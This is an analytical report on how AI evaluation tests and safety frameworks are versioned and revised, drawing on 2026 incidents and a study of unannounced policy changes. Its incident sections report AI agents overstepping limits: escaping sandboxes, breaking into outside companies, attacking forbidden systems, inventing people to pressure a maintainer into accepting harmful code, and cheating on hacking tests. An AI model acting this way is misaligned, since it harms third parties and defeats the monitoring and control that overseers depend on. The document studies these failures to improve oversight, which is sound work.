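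People who use a test rely mainly on its scores, so a version number for a test should describe what happens to them. The following is an adaptation and not an established convention:

| Part | What it means for a test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Major | New scores are not comparable with old ones | A longer time limit |
| Minor | The test gains results, which testers report separately, and existing scores keep their meaning | A new module |
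| Patch | The change cannot alter any score | A clearer sentence in the manual |

Versioning a test differs from versioning software mainly in how bug fixes are classified. Most software bug fixes are patches, but correcting a test's grader that rejects right answers is a major change, however small the edit, because it raises some models' scores.

Testers usually can't establish that a change is a patch by running the test again. They would need about 1,560 attempts on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift in a model's success rate from 50% to 55%, but AISI used ten attempts per model on The Last Ones. Instead, they have to argue from how the change works or, if only the grader has changed, re-mark stored answers and confirm that every mark stays the same. If they can do neither, it is safer to call the change major.

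Public evaluation software uses simpler schemes. *Your First Task*, a guide to adding tests to the popular open-source program lm-evaluation-harness, asks contributors to give each test a single version number, raise it for any breaking change, and add an entry to the test's changelog. A new number shows that something important has changed, but readers must check the changelog to find out whether the change affects scores.

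Inspect Evals, a public collection of more than 200 tests for AISI's Inspect software, records two kinds of change separately. Its *Task Versioning* gives each test a number and a letter, starting at 1-A. The number goes up when scores may no longer be comparable, for example after a change to the prompts, the data or the scoring, or a bug fix that affects results. The letter changes when a developer alters how users start the test, for example by renaming a setting. Neither is ever reset, so 1-C can become 2-C but not 2-A.

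The version number in Inspect Evals serves the same purpose as the major number in the adapted scheme. Inspect Evals has no direct equivalent of a minor version. When one evaluation contains several tests, they share a changelog and get new versions together, so a change to one can make the others' scores look as if they are no longer comparable either. Giving each module its own number prevents this.

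The collection also has its own version number, which follows the ordinary software convention. Inspect Evals' *Versioning and Changelog Policy* counts a fix to a scorer as a patch to the collection, which raises the least important part of the collection's version number, even though the same fix can raise the most important part of the test's. A developer that reports only the software version therefore gives readers little idea whether its scores are comparable with older ones.

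Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* works through such a case with MLE-Bench, in which models enter past machine-learning competitions. On 26 February 2026, the test went from 3-A to 4-B, and one of the changes was to raise a time limit to six minutes. The guide gives illustrative figures for the share of competitions in which two models make a valid submission:

| | Version 3 | Version 4 |
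|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5 | 94.0% | 95.5% |

Someone who tested GPT-4o before the update and GPT-5 after it would see a gain of 4.6 points. Testing both models on the same version gives a gain of 3.1 or 3.5 points, depending on the version, so about a quarter to a third of the apparent improvement came from the update to the test. The standard errors range from 4.4 to 7 points, so even the corrected gain could be due to chance.

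Testers can restore the comparison by running the old model on the new version, if the model is still available, or the new model on the old version. The second option needs a working archive. Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* explains how to install archived versions, but archived code may not be enough. Version 3-A of MLE-Bench was created because one competition, on recognising whales, had become unavailable, and reinstalling the earlier code would not bring the competition back.

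### A change record for a cyber evaluation

A hacking test that counts only completed steps would miss attacks on systems outside the test, like those Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. Suppose that an institute's hacking test, at version 2.3.1, has 40 tasks, and that its staff want to add a module on whether an agent acts outside its authorised scope, meaning the machines it has permission to attack. Their record could look like this:

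| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | Number 14, from the agent-testing team, 3 August |
| Reason | Agents have attacked systems they had no permission to attack, and the current score ignores this |
| Change | 20 new scenarios, ten attempts each. The prompt lists the permitted machines, and the network also contains vulnerable machines that are off limits |
| Score | Attempts in which the agent attacks a forbidden machine, as a share of all attempts and of attempts in which it found one |
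| Parts left alone | The 40 existing tasks, with their prompts, allowances and grader |
| Class | Ordinary |
| Effects | No change to existing scores; 200 more attempts per model; no threshold uses the new score yet |
| Precautions | Every machine is simulated, and the network has no route to the internet |
| Approval | The head of evaluations, advised by a security specialist from outside the team |
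| Trial | Three older models take versions 2.3.1 and 2.4.0 |
| Conditions for success | The files for the existing tasks are identical, and the grader agrees with human readers on at least 95 of 100 attempts |
| Effective date | Models whose testing begins on or after 1 October |
| Transition | The pass mark is provisional until 31 December, but testers report every breach to the developer at once |
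| Archive | Version 2.3.1, its software, and all answers from the trial |
| Next review | 1 April, by the head of evaluations |
| New version | 2.4.0 |

The change is minor because the module has its own scenarios and score. Adding the list of permitted machines to the 40 existing prompts would have saved 200 attempts per model, but an agent that has to stay off some machines may take a different route or give up earlier. The old hacking scores would then not be comparable with the new ones, so the change would be major and the version would be 3.0.0. Combining the new and old scores into a single total would also make the change major.

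The record includes attacks both as a share of all attempts and as a share of the attempts in which the model finds a forbidden machine, because either share could mislead by itself. Suppose a weak model finds a forbidden machine in 20 of 200 attempts and attacks it in 10 of them, while a strong model finds one in 180 of 200 attempts and attacks it in 18. Over all attempts, the weak model looks better behaved, at 5% compared with 9%, but it attacks in half of the attempts in which it finds a machine, compared with a tenth for the strong model. If the team recorded only the first share and switched to the second a year later, it would need a new major version of the module.

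The new score also has limited precision. A model that never attacks a forbidden machine in 200 independent attempts could still have a true attack rate of up to about 1.5%, which would mean many attacks if customers run the agent thousands of times a day. The pass mark is provisional so that staff can see some real results before they decide how low a rate is acceptable.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have written down

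OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May (OpenAI, 2026), describes how the company meets the requirements of California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. The older Preparedness Framework remains the basis of OpenAI's approach to severe risks. Section 7 lists who may propose an update: the Safety Advisory Group, the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief information security and compliance officers, the general counsel, and executive leadership. The legal department oversees the process and, working with other staff, decides which updates are necessary.

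OpenAI presents material updates "for oversight" to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary. Section 7 doesn't give either body the power to approve or reject an update, or name anyone else who must approve it. OpenAI publishes material changes and its reasons for them in a changelog within 30 days of the update, so a new rule can be in force for a month before outsiders see it. Section 7 doesn't define "material". If the legal department considers a change immaterial, the section doesn't require OpenAI to present it to either body or to publish an explanation.

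OpenAI also assesses at least once every 12 months whether the framework is still adequate. The legal department considers changes in the law, models' abilities and safeguards, as well as new standards and incidents elsewhere in the industry. OpenAI has marked some parts as likely to change. It calls most of its risk tiers for loss of control "exploratory" and says its approach to harmful manipulation may change substantially.

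These rules cover the framework's text, not the tests. An OpenAI engineer who replaces a grader changes nothing in the document, so section 7 doesn't apply. The framework's second tier for hacking repeats the High threshold in the Preparedness Framework almost word for word, but the Preparedness Framework has a different approval process, in which the chief executive decides. So someone has to keep the two thresholds consistent while OpenAI rewrites the older document.

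Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no veto. Anthropic must publish the new version on or before the date it takes effect and record the differences in a changelog.

The policy went through four updates in the 134 days after the rewrite of February 2026. The first version had lasted 392 days.

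| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite; introduces published safety roadmaps and risk reports |
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clearer threshold for automated AI research; confirms that Anthropic may pause even where the policy doesn't require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April | The trust may request outside reviews and approves the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May | New wording of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
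| 3.4 | 8 July | Threshold for automated AI research revised again; unredacted risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance; Anthropic must disclose when it redacts a public report |

Three of the versions from 3.1 to 3.4 changed the wording of a capability threshold, although their numbering could make them look like minor updates. In version 3.0, Anthropic had described AI research as dramatically faster if AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic acknowledged that people could read this as a doubling of either progress or researchers' productivity, and chose the first in version 3.1. The difference is large, because twice the effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress. Anthropic also explains in a footnote what doubling means for exponential growth. If effective computing power normally grows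 ninefold in a year, twice the rate of progress means 81-fold growth, because two years of growth would happen in one.

Version 3.4 dealt with another unclear case, in which AI tools double the pace of progress but other factors, such as a shortage of good training data, halve it, so the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic decided that a model in this situation would not have crossed the threshold, because the trend might continue without accelerating. Someone applying the earlier wording to the same evidence could have concluded that the model had crossed it. By the standard proposed above for tests, that makes 3.4 a major change. Anthropic numbers its versions by how much of the document it rewrote, so readers have to check the changelog to find out whether a threshold has moved.

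The changelog is fairly informative about small updates. Anthropic has published redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for the rewrites, 2.0 and 3.0, where a redline would have been hard to read. It explained the reasons for version 3.0 in a separate announcement.

Anthropic also keeps some material outside the policy so that the material is easier to change. Its safety goals are in a separate roadmap, which it can revise without issuing a new version of the policy. It says it will try not to make goals less ambitious merely because it has failed to meet them, and it keeps old roadmaps online. If its safeguards no longer match the description in a risk report, it has to report noteworthy differences, usually in the next risk report.

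An approval process also determines how firm a commitment is. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published on the day of the policy's rewrite, points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy, including key commitments, although readers easily got the impression that it couldn't. Board approval and a public changelog make a change slower and more visible, but they don't prevent it.

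### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to medical devices in advance. Normally, a manufacturer has to apply to the FDA again before it makes a significant change to a device. This is awkward for AI software, which manufacturers may want to retrain often. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) explains that a manufacturer can instead include a predetermined change control plan in its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without applying again.

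Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan has three parts: a description of the planned modifications; a modification protocol, which sets out how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them; and an assessment of their benefits and risks. According to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024), the manufacturer should give a reason for each modification, and the FDA recommends a table that matches each one to the relevant parts of the protocol. The protocol also contains predefined acceptance criteria. For example, the maker of tumour-detection software might plan to retrain it on scans from a new machine, and promise to release the retrained version only if it finds at least 95% of the tumours in a reserved set of scans.

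King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices* quotes the FDA's draft advice that manufacturers include "only a few, specific modifications that can be verified and validated" in a predetermined change control plan. The FDA Group lists changes that generally fall outside a plan, including those that address safety problems or recalls, add new groups of patients, or may need new clinical data. A manufacturer making a significant change outside its plan has to go back to the FDA.

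The idea applies most directly to the AI model itself, which is a product like the tumour software. A developer could specify in advance what further training it plans and which results the updated model must achieve. OpenAI's current commitment is looser. For models subject to the EU's AI Act, it updates its risk report if it has good reason to think that a change, such as further training, has materially undermined its grounds for accepting the risks. It may also run lighter evaluations when it releases an updated model, but its framework doesn't list planned changes and the results each must achieve.

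Applying the idea to a test is harder. The manufacturer can check each new version of the tumour software against the same reserved scans. Testers who revise a test have no such fixed standard and must rely on older models, human experts and their own judgement. They could require older models to score within five points of their previous results on the revised test. This would work for replacing leaked tasks, since the new tasks should measure the same ability as the old ones. But if both versions of the test miss the same danger, the new one will still pass, and a revision that exposes the danger may fail because it changes the scores.

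Evaluators can therefore approve some kinds of maintenance in advance, such as replacing leaked tasks or moving to a new grader that agrees with human experts at least as often as the old one. The plan should also specify when each change happens, because a developer that can choose the timing can wait until the change helps its own model. It would also help if someone outside the company authorised the plan, as the FDA does for devices.

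A new threat model is more like a new group of patients, and it needs a full review. A plan for testing single harmful prompts could have covered new prompts of the same kind, but not a switch to long conversations.

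## What should start a revision, and how fast did evaluators act in 2026?

Evaluators can start a full review after an incident, when a model reaches a certain level of ability, when the test shows signs of failing, or on a date they set in advance.

| Trigger | What it can find | What it misses | Who can suppress it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | Dangers that nobody had imagined | Harm that nobody notices or that hasn't happened yet | Whoever notices it first, unless a victim goes public |
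| Capability level | Danger before it causes harm | Danger below the threshold, or of a kind that has no threshold | Whoever runs the tests, and the executives who act on them |
| Failing test | Saturation, cheating and broken tasks | Threats that the test never covered | Whoever holds the scores and transcripts |
| Date | Slow drift and neglected parts of a procedure | Anything too urgent for the next review | Whoever does the review, by doing it superficially |

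Between July and December 2026, OpenAI, AISI and Anthropic all had to change how they ran dangerous tests, and each of these triggers contributed or could have.

### Incidents

OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, from 11 to 13 July (OpenAI, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026). OpenAI was running the hacking test ExploitGym internally and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. The models were looking for the test's solutions. The test environment gave them no direct internet access, but they found a way out. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype.

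Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own models. OpenAI therefore had little chance of keeping the incident secret, even if it had wanted to.

Under its existing procedure, OpenAI did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It concentrated on models in internal use and on its main reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards, because it considered these the riskiest. Nobody was monitoring the model that escaped. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said this was because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

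AISI had its own incident from 25 to 28 July, during its 122 runs comparing an old simulated network with a new one. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of these actions. In the most serious case, an agent invented several people and used them to pressure the maintainer of a public software project to accept harmful code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

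AISI had deliberately given these agents the internet access a real attacker would have, so they did not have to escape. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. OpenAI's disclosure came four days before the first of these actions, and AISI could have used it as a warning.

The main weakness of relying on incidents to start a revision is that an incident cannot start one until someone knows about it. Anthropic discovered the break-ins it disclosed in July only after OpenAI's disclosure, Axios reported. The misconfigured evaluations went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

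### Capability levels

Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. In early August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. From 7 August, it required monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools. It formally rated the model Critical 25 days later.

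Astra had no part in the Hugging Face breach, so OpenAI was slowing its release over what the model might do. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing its own model over hacking concerns. Anthropic had once promised to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's control over them, but withdrew that promise in February.

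Under the same threshold, OpenAI was not required to have safeguards during development in July. Its framework at the time required them only once a model was Critical, and OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High. The model was therefore below the threshold for internal protection when it helped break into another company from inside OpenAI's research environment. Either the threshold was too high, or OpenAI was wrong to tie protection during testing to that threshold at all. The second explanation is more convincing, because testers who switch off a model's safeguards create a danger that its release version may not have.

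OpenAI's leadership can also suppress this trigger by rejecting the Safety Advisory Group's advice on safeguards. A rule that applies when testers "cannot rule out" an ability is harder to avoid than one that requires them to demonstrate it, because a developer cannot escape it by leaving the evidence inconclusive, but it also causes more false alarms.

AISI could have tied its permission for internet access to a capability level. For example, the permission could have named the strongest model for which staff had assessed the risk, and expired when they wanted to test a stronger one. Someone would then have had to reconsider the permission before Mythos 5's first run.

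On 30 November, OpenAI proposed capability triggers for the whole industry. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, starting with evidence that they could monitor their models well enough. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, a Ukrainian news report, says OpenAI considers perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, the closest available approximation to an IQ score for models. Testers could track perplexity without building new hacking tasks every few months, but they could not tell from such a general score which dangerous skill had improved.

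### Signs that the test is failing

On 21 July, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. Cheating distorts scores and is also a warning that models will take routes nobody intended. AISI's own incident began four days later, which left little time to act on the published finding, although the researchers must have known about it somewhat earlier.

Some tasks were also faulty. In several runs, a misconfigured prompt implied that the agent could succeed only by going beyond the intended task. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions, so this cannot be the whole explanation. Staff could have found the faulty prompts by checking beforehand that every task had a solution within the rules.

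Saturation is a more visible sign, but it can come too late to be useful. AISI started building harder networks after Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in April. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. It took five months to design, build and secure, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI had planned to use it for several months. Henry de Zoete, who heads the institute, said staff had expected this series of tests to last much longer, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

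AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models succeeded in every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. News reports focused on a run of just over five hours. The median for GPT-6.2 Astra was 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

Among the models AISI tested, the success rate went straight from 0% to 100%. Testers who wait for a model to solve a test before building the next one could go five months without a test that can rule anything out. AISI started early, in response to The Last Ones, but there was still no period when Zero Energy could reassure anyone about the newest models. For hacking, it probably makes sense to start building the next test before the current one goes into use.

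Zero Energy also had a fault, a network misconfiguration that let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI calls its results a floor on the models' abilities, and more computing power or better tools might improve those results, but this fault made the test easier than its designers intended.

### Dates

A scheduled review can start without anyone admitting a mistake, and outsiders who know the date can ask about its result. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that developers commonly promise periodic updates in their safety policies. Under EU rules, OpenAI also reconsiders the safety reports for its most capable models at least every six months, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

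The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, so the promised annual review was due by about April 2026, three months before the breach. A careful reviewer could have asked which runs with tools had no one monitoring them. OpenAI published no new version that spring, though a review doesn't have to lead to one.

An annual review may be frequent enough for the wording of a safety framework, but it is too slow for a set of hacking tasks or a decision to give agents internet access. In December the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

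### From incident to rule to document

After an incident, an organisation can issue an interim rule, a temporary instruction that staff follow until someone revises the permanent document.

| | OpenAI | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | 11–13 July | 25–28 July | From April |
| Staff discovered their models' role | 20 July | 28 July | By 30 July |
| First interim measure | By 21 July | 28 July | By 31 August |
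| Time from end of incident to interim measure | At most 8 days | Same day | Unknown; at most 32 days from disclosure |
| Revision | No new Preparedness Framework known by 2 December | Three promised changes made by 1 October | Unknown |
| Time from end of incident to revision | At least 142 days | 65 days | Unknown |

AISI stopped all related evaluations within about an hour of discovering the problem. In August it published its incident report and paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations until it had made three changes. It would control internet access more tightly and require staff to justify granting it. It would monitor evaluations as they ran, with the ability to block actions outside the task. It would redesign evaluations on the assumption that a capable model may exceed its instructions. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous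 capabilities* (2026) that it had made these changes and could resume most evaluation work.

By then AISI also had a new test of similar behaviour. On 28 September, 62 days after the incident, it published results from simulations in which agents could attack software suppliers outside their task. Astra attacked them in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

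Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026).

OpenAI extended its rules in stages:

| Date | What OpenAI did | Days since the breach ended |
|---|---|---|
| By 21 July | Began restricting its research systems, including a pause on runs in research clusters that could execute code or reach the internet through tools | 8 |
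| 7 August | Required monitoring for all use of Astra with tools | 25 |
| 18 August | Described its new rules and announced that it would extend the Preparedness Framework | 36 |
| 29 September | Published initial guidelines for reinforcement learning | 78 |
| 18 November | Described its safeguards for research, internal use and public release | 128 |

By 18 August, OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

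The September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, and OpenAI said it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices" (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*). OpenAI's November account also covers the later stages. Models in training get no live internet access. Once OpenAI releases a model internally, staff can connect it to the internet and to the company's messages and code, so OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on live monitoring, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

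None of these publications is a new version of the Preparedness Framework. In early December, the latest known version was still the one from April 2025, which OpenAI had called a "living document". Staff had new rules to follow in the meantime, so the delay did not leave the company unprotected. But anyone who wanted to know OpenAI's commitments had to read the framework alongside several announcements and work out which statements were still in force. In July, OpenAI had also dissolved the preparedness team, which owned the framework. That may have slowed the rewrite, though there is no direct evidence of this.

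The comparison with AISI is a little unfair to OpenAI, because AISI was changing its own test procedures, while OpenAI had to reconsider a policy that also governs release decisions. OpenAI was also responding to both the breach and the findings about Astra, and says its changes were not simply a reaction to the breach. Its 142 days are therefore an imprecise measure of how quickly an incident leads to a new document.

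### What pauses and quick rules cost

Models can keep improving while evaluations are paused, which can leave the evidence about them out of date. OpenAI started releasing Astra on 3 September, while AISI's highest-risk cyber evaluations were still paused. AISI did test Astra in simulations, but it did not publish the Zero Energy result until 89 days after the release began. It is unclear how much of the delay came from the pause and how much from building the network.

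Such delays matter because defenders need warning. The NCSC, citing AISI, estimates that openly downloadable models are four to six months behind the best closed models at hacking. AISI took about two months to return to most of its work, which is a third to a half of that lead. OpenAI reduced the problem by also slowing development, including a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it planned to release, but a public institute can pause only its own tests.

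A rule written in a hurry may also cover only the incident that prompted it. OpenAI's first restrictions applied to its own research clusters. On 29 July, another incident occurred during a hacking evaluation involving the outside security firm Irregular. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI later promised to review its procedures for outside testing, including requests for internet access and the conditions for stopping a run.

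On 20 September, OpenAI's isolation failed again by a different route when a model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access. This time, the company's monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI also replayed the July records through the new system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. Both results come from OpenAI, but the September case is better evidence than the replay because OpenAI had built the system with the July incident in mind.

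Interim rules might fit the problem better if each had an expiry date. Staff would then have to decide, after learning more about what went wrong, whether to add the rule to the permanent document, widen it or drop it.

Tighter isolation can also make a test less realistic. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download the tools a real attacker would use. Without those tools, an agent might fail for a reason that would not stop a criminal, and testers would underestimate the danger. Other compromises make a test too easy. Zero Energy had no human defenders, and AISI turned off one of Windows' security features because it worked badly in the virtual machines that contained the test. Because a contained test can be too hard or too easy, testers cannot assume that it understates what a model can do.

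With live monitoring, testers can keep evaluations more realistic, because they can allow some internet access and stop an agent that misuses it. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the runs it covers. That is a large expense across a company's training, but the same rate would add only about $34 to the median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy.

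## Do revisions strengthen or weaken the tests, and can outsiders tell?

After the incidents of July 2026, OpenAI, AISI and Anthropic all tightened the way they ran dangerous tests. But developers have more often loosened than tightened their written commitments about testing and safeguards. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of developers' safety frameworks and found that three-quarters of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them elsewhere. Someone who relied on the developers' announcements and changelogs would have missed most of what changed.

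### Counting changes that nobody announced

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public frameworks of twelve developers, 43 versions in all, along with nine companion documents. Seven of the developers had issued more than one version: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the South Korean internet company Naver. Zhu traced twelve of their revisions in detail.

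Zhu counted as a commitment any statement in which a developer commits itself to a practice, whether the wording is as strong as "must" or as weak as "may". For each commitment, Zhu looked for its counterpart in the next version and recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated it, then searched the new version for additions. This produced 710 entries. A change counts as material if it alters the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who has to act, how strong the obligation is (for example, by replacing "will" with "may"), what the developer discloses, or what follows from a result. Changes such as renumbering a section are not material.

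For each material change, Zhu asked what a person would learn from the developer's account of the revision alone. The change is announced if that person would know what had changed and in which direction. It is partly announced if the account mentions the commitment, or the group it belongs to, without the direction or substance. Otherwise it is silent. If a revision has M material changes, of which P are partly announced and S are silent, the two rates are:

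Strict rate = (S + P) / M

Lenient rate = S / M

xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so it has no rate. The other eight revisions had 392 material changes:

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
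| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

The 95% confidence intervals are 59% to 69% for the overall strict rate and 26% to 35% for the lenient one. Both rates depend on how finely one divides the text, because developers tend to describe their changes by theme. When Zhu counted whole sections, and treated a section as announced if the developer had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

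Even the strict rate is lenient in one respect. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised to delete a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) in some circumstances. It dropped the promise from version 3.0 without mentioning this in the announcement. Zhu still coded the change as announced, because Anthropic had explained that it was replacing its unilateral commitments with "more realistic" ones.

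By Zhu's count, Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words but fully identified only 28 of 86 changes. Itemised changelogs did slightly better than prose, with a strict underreporting rate of 61% compared with 70%, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Zhu suggests that developers who publish more separate items leave less unreported. The rank correlation is −0.58, but it is based on only eight revisions and shrinks to −0.13 when items are counted per material change.

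Redlines are more useful than prose accounts of changes. Anthropic is the only developer that publishes them, and Zhu lists five, including one for version 3.4. When Zhu traced the small revision from 3.0 to 3.1, the redline marked all five material changes, while the two prose accounts published beside it omitted or only partly announced two of them. This is expected, because a redline marks every edit, but it doesn't show which edits matter. Anthropic also never said whether two of the five changes were strengthening or weakening ones.

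### What the changes look like

Google DeepMind's version 3.0, from September 2025, changed its threshold for automated AI research from progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The edit is small but important to evaluators, because it removed both the rough number and the specific period they could compare with. Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels, so Zhu coded the change as partly announced.

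In the same sentence, the threshold also narrowed from covering a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development to covering only one that "has been used" for this. Testers can check before release what a model can do, but they may have to wait for evidence of what people have done with it.

Anthropic made a larger change in October 2024. In version 1.0 it had committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. In version 2.0 it said that if it could not immediately implement its next set of safeguards, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account of the revision and coded it as silent. Some promises to pause lasted until version 3.0, including one to pause training if a model became too capable for the company's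 security.

Developers can choose to say plainly that a revision weakens a rule. In April 2026 Meta changed its rule for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and said exactly that in its changelog.

Nine files changed without getting a new version label. Most of the differences were harmless, such as a corrected surname or a repaired link, and only Meta's file changed materially. By 28 March 2025, Meta had edited version 1.1 of its framework so that it no longer covered models that merely match the most capable existing ones. Meta had also changed the trigger for withholding a model from "a catastrophic outcome" to "a threat scenario". Two people could therefore both cite version 1.1 correctly and disagree about which models it covered. A version number identifies a text reliably only if the developer never reuses it, so Zhu stored a digital fingerprint of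 each file.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. On the strict reading, 70% of these were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Zhu considers two explanations from the sociology of organisations. People who write changelogs may record the changes they intended and overlook the rest, but this would hide strengthenings as often as weakenings. Organisations may also describe what they add more readily than what they loosen, which fits the data better. Zhu does not infer an intent to conceal, since changelog writers may just be keener on the new parts.

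The 75% figure is easy to misread because it leaves out 173 new commitments. When they are included, 48% of all material changes were weakenings, removals or relocations. Some of the additions may matter very little, and Naver's are overcounted because only a summary of its earlier version is public. But leaving additions out probably makes a developer that replaces one broad promise with three specific ones look worse than it should. Zhu also counted a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another. Without these 54 mixed cases, the 75% falls to 70%.

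The finding that weakenings are less visible than strengthenings is less secure, because it depends on how partly announced changes are counted. On the lenient reading, which counts them as announced, 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings were silent, which is practically no difference. Weakenings were silent more often than strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions, but several of those seven had only two to four strengthenings.

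Coders also found partial announcements the hardest to identify. Zhu was the only person who coded the commitments. A Claude model helped with the first pass, Claude models carried out the checks, and Zhu decided the disputed cases. Two models that had not taken part in the first pass coded a sample of 50 commitments. Their agreement with Zhu on whether a change was material was 0.94 and 1.00 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. On whether a change was announced, partly announced or silent, their agreement was only 0.59 and 0.60, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

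Zhu's re-examination of disputed cases lowered the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, but the strict rate only from 67% to 64%. The lenient rate therefore deserves much less confidence than its narrow interval suggests. Anthropic makes Claude and also wrote the policies behind 165 of the 392 changes. There is no evidence that this biased the coding, but human coders would be a better check, and Zhu has released the materials for such a check.

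Nobody has made the same count for other regulated documents, so we cannot tell whether 64% is high. Car-testing rules or surgical guidelines might do no better.

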